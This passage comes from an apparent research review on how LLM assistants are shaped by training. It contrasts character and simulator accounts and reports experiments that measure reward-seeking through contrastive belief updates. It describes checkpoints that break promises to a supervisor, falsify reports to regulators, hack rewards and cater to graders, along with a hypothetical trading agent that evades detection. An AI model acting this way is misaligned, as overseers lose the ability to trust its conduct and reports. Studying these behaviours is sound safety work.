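Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, has since argued for describing models in units that are smaller than characters and closer to how training works. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions in certain contexts, and training gives some patterns more influence and others less. In these terms, training on the insecure code might strengthen a pattern of exploiting the user's trust, which then also operates outside coding. The two descriptions differ in what else they predict will change. If training selects a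 whole character, traits that go together in people should appear together in the model, even when they had no part in producing the rewarded answer. The bird-name results fit that prediction well.

### Is there anything behind the character?

AI assistants sometimes describe themselves as though they were human. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Training probably did not reward this, but it makes sense if the model bases its Assistant character partly on human characters.

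Language models also seem to draw on fiction about AI. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and training an assistant seems unlikely to produce a real desire for them. A model's confession to a goal can therefore be weak evidence that it has that goal.

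Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and nonsense strings found by automated search can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network portraying the Assistant badly, like an author who gets a fact wrong. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic slips, but almost any unhuman behaviour could count as a poor portrayal, which makes the account hard to refute.

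They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a *shoggoth* (named after a fictional monster), which has alien goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple learned mechanism called a *router* chooses which character to run.

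A router can produce behaviour that no character intends. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would make the system deceptive even though Bob is telling the truth. A router would do a similar job inside the network to the separate program in Yang and colleagues' control system, which ranked the possible kinds of player and picked the best.

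One experiment suggests that an assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes outside the assistant's turns. The experimenters wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. In one case, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

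A pure predictor of what users write would have no reason to favour either side of a fair coin, so the later training must have changed more than the Assistant's lines. A shoggoth that shares the Assistant's preferences would explain the result, as would a simulator in which the Assistant's traits affect everything it writes, or one that has learned to tell stories that turn out the way the Assistant prefers. Outside dialogue, the trained models mostly still behave like base models. When given a bare request for a poem about cats, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as part of a computer file.

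### Giving a model opposed beliefs

An assistant might solve a task because its user wants it solved or because a solution will score well. The two motives lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the motives by changing what models believed about their graders. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

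Reward-seeking is different from *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that steered a racing boat in circles because circling earned points. The program was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model that avoids faking a test result because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

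The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers pick a harmless choice of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and a second authority whose wishes can conflict with the grader's, such as users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents on each authority's supposed preference, in forms such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. They train a second copy on the reverse.
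4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotes.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested. The documents describe what the authorities reward but not how AI models respond. If they had shown models obeying graders, a simulator could have copied those models and looked like a reward-seeker.

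Including a second authority solves a problem that the team met in early trials. When a model learned only that the grader liked a certain style, it often inferred that users liked it too, so adopting the style might have been an attempt to help them. With opposed preferences, the model can't satisfy both. Let $p$ be how often a style appears when the grader likes it and the other authority dislikes it, and $q$ how often it appears when their preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

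$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

and a positive number means the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, so a change in the measure is more informative than a single reading.

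They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

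The best reason to take the result seriously is that the increase was specific to the grader. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, they should also have become more responsive to other conflicts, such as those between users and leadership.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

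| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87% even before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing wasn't what made it dishonest. When it instead learned that the grader rewarded honesty, this made it mostly keep its word, even though it had also learned that its developer's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

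Training models to hack their rewards also made them more sensitive to the grader. This training raised the average difference in rates on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and similar training raised it from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The models and their training differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ, but a positive result from one run of o3 can't establish what reinforcement learning usually does.

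### A character who wants high marks

The character account is compatible with a reward-seeking assistant. Many people in the training data write whatever will please an examiner, and an answer that exploits a faulty test is evidence that the assistant is that kind of character. However, an honest and correct answer fits a helpful character at least as well as it fits one who wants to please the examiner. Unless training often rewards answers that a helpful character wouldn't give, the account provides little reason to expect reward-seeking to grow. Reinforcement learning selects whatever scores well, which explains the growth more directly.

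By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the late checkpoint is to some extent goal-directed towards the grader's approval, because it acts differently when different actions earn approval. This is stronger evidence of a goal than a high goal-directedness score on a single task, which a fixed habit could also produce. But the experiment tested models only as assistants, so it doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the Assistant character or to the network.

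An experimenter could look for the difference by having the same checkpoint write as other characters who have no reason to care about a grader, such as a lazy student or the villain of a novel. If their choices also shifted towards whatever the documents said the grader liked, a reward-seeking Assistant would not be enough to explain the result. The coin-flip experiment had this form, though it tested preferences between tasks. Leakage could explain its result, and the experimenter would have to rule that out here too.

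### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

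The starting point for any such account is how a trait's frequency changes in one round of training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, independently arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ marks whether an answer has the trait, $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability before rescaling, and bars denote averages.

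Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers have a trait, reasoning about the grader. Eight of those 10 are correct, and so are 54 of the other 90. If training keeps only the correct answers, the trait's share rises from 10% to 8/62, or 12.9%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance is 0.08 − 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.018, and 0.018/0.62 is 0.029. If the success rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 4/3, so more than half of the answers would have it after eight rounds.

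The trait can spread without causing the success. For example, answers that mention the grader may also be longer and more careful, and the care makes them correct. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, and found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

Training in a variety of environments favors strategies that work in all of them, because those strategies are reinforced in every round. Suppose training has 20 rounds, split evenly among the environments, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that earns reward in it. Each environment has a trick that works only there. Catering to the grader works in every environment but starts out one-thousandth as common as each trick. With one environment, both strategies double 20 times, so catering to the grader stays rare. With two environments,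 each trick doubles only ten times, so catering to the grader ends up about as common as each trick. With four, each trick doubles only five times, and catering to the grader ends up about 33 times as common as each trick.

*Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. When variety and initial likelihood were both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating was roughly a straight line. As Puria (2026) restates the mechanism in *Puria's Shortform*, rewarding a behaviour also reinforces the motivation behind it, and the effect spreads to other tasks according to how similar they are. Without that spread, catering to the grader would have no advantage over a trick that works on only one task.

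Doing what the user intends also works in nearly every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. Reward-seeking has the advantage in environments where the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. Models with other motives could exploit those mistakes too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The arithmetic therefore supports the spread of some general strategy more firmly than the spread of reward-seeking in particular.

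### Which property drives the other

*Simulators vs Agents*, a 2025 series of posts by Petillo and colleagues, treats "agent", "tool" and "simulator" as different ways of looking at a language model, and accepts that a real system can mix all three. For a system that is both an agent and a simulator, the series considers which property directs its behaviour and uses the other. An agent might simulate people to get what it wants from them, or a simulator might produce agents because the text it predicts is full of them.

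Some readers objected that the two views don't conflict, because people are agents and a model that simulates them will act like one. They thought "simulators *of* agents" would be a better title. Petillo and colleagues agree that this describes base models, but reply that a system can also act like an agent without simulating one. A network that imitates chess masters should make a master's mistakes, while AlphaZero always tries to win. They think reinforcement learning makes language models more like AlphaZero, producing an agent that uses a simulator's output. The o3 experiment gives that view some support. The objection is right that "agent" and "simulator" are compatible terms, but whether a model keeps the limits and mistakes of the people it learned from is a factual question.

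The distinction affects what can go wrong. The post *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* imagines an AI that trades stocks for a company. If the AI is mainly an agent, a penalty for insider trading gives it a reason to avoid detection, and it will break the law whenever that looks like the easier way to make money. If it is mainly a simulator, it will behave as its character would. A well-chosen character will usually resist pressure to break the law, but could give in if the company pushes hard enough. The post rates the simulator's risk as mild to moderate and the agent's as high.

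Part of its reasoning is that a simulator learns a broad picture of human values before any character in it forms a goal, while a system trained from scratch on a reward starts with the goal. A commenter pointed out that a faithful simulation of a person isn't aligned either, because people have their own aims and don't automatically want what a user wants. The reply conceded this and limited the claim to one kind of danger, the relentless pursuit of alien goals. A system could also know what people value without caring about it, as a swindler does.

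Marks and colleagues draw more practical advice from the character account. They suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, because the Assistant may otherwise take after science fiction villains. They would also train a model to say that it can't reveal its instructions rather than pretend not to know them, since rewarding the pretence could make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. They expect dangerous traits to be familiar ones, such as ambition or resentment, so researchers could use examples from human writing to look for them inside a network.

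Højmark and colleagues are less optimistic about what training and testing can achieve. A reward-seeking model that predicts honesty is being graded will pass an honesty test, so its score won't show how it behaves when nobody is grading. Punishing a lie may teach the model only that lies of that kind lose points. More varied training may not help either, because a reward-seeking model that predicts its graders correctly gets the same scores as a model that has the intended goals. They recommend looking for reward-seeking throughout training instead of waiting until the model is finished.

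The disagreement is sharpest over what an assistant's good behaviour shows. If the character account is complete, consistent good behaviour in varied situations is evidence of a good character, which should also behave well in new situations. If the assistant is seeking reward, the same behaviour mainly shows that it has correctly judged what its graders reward. Training on stories about honest AI systems could improve either kind of assistant, but a reward-seeker would treat the stories as information about what earns reward. To tell the two apart, developers could train a copy of the assistant on those stories together with documents claiming that its grader rewards deception, then test whether it stays honest.
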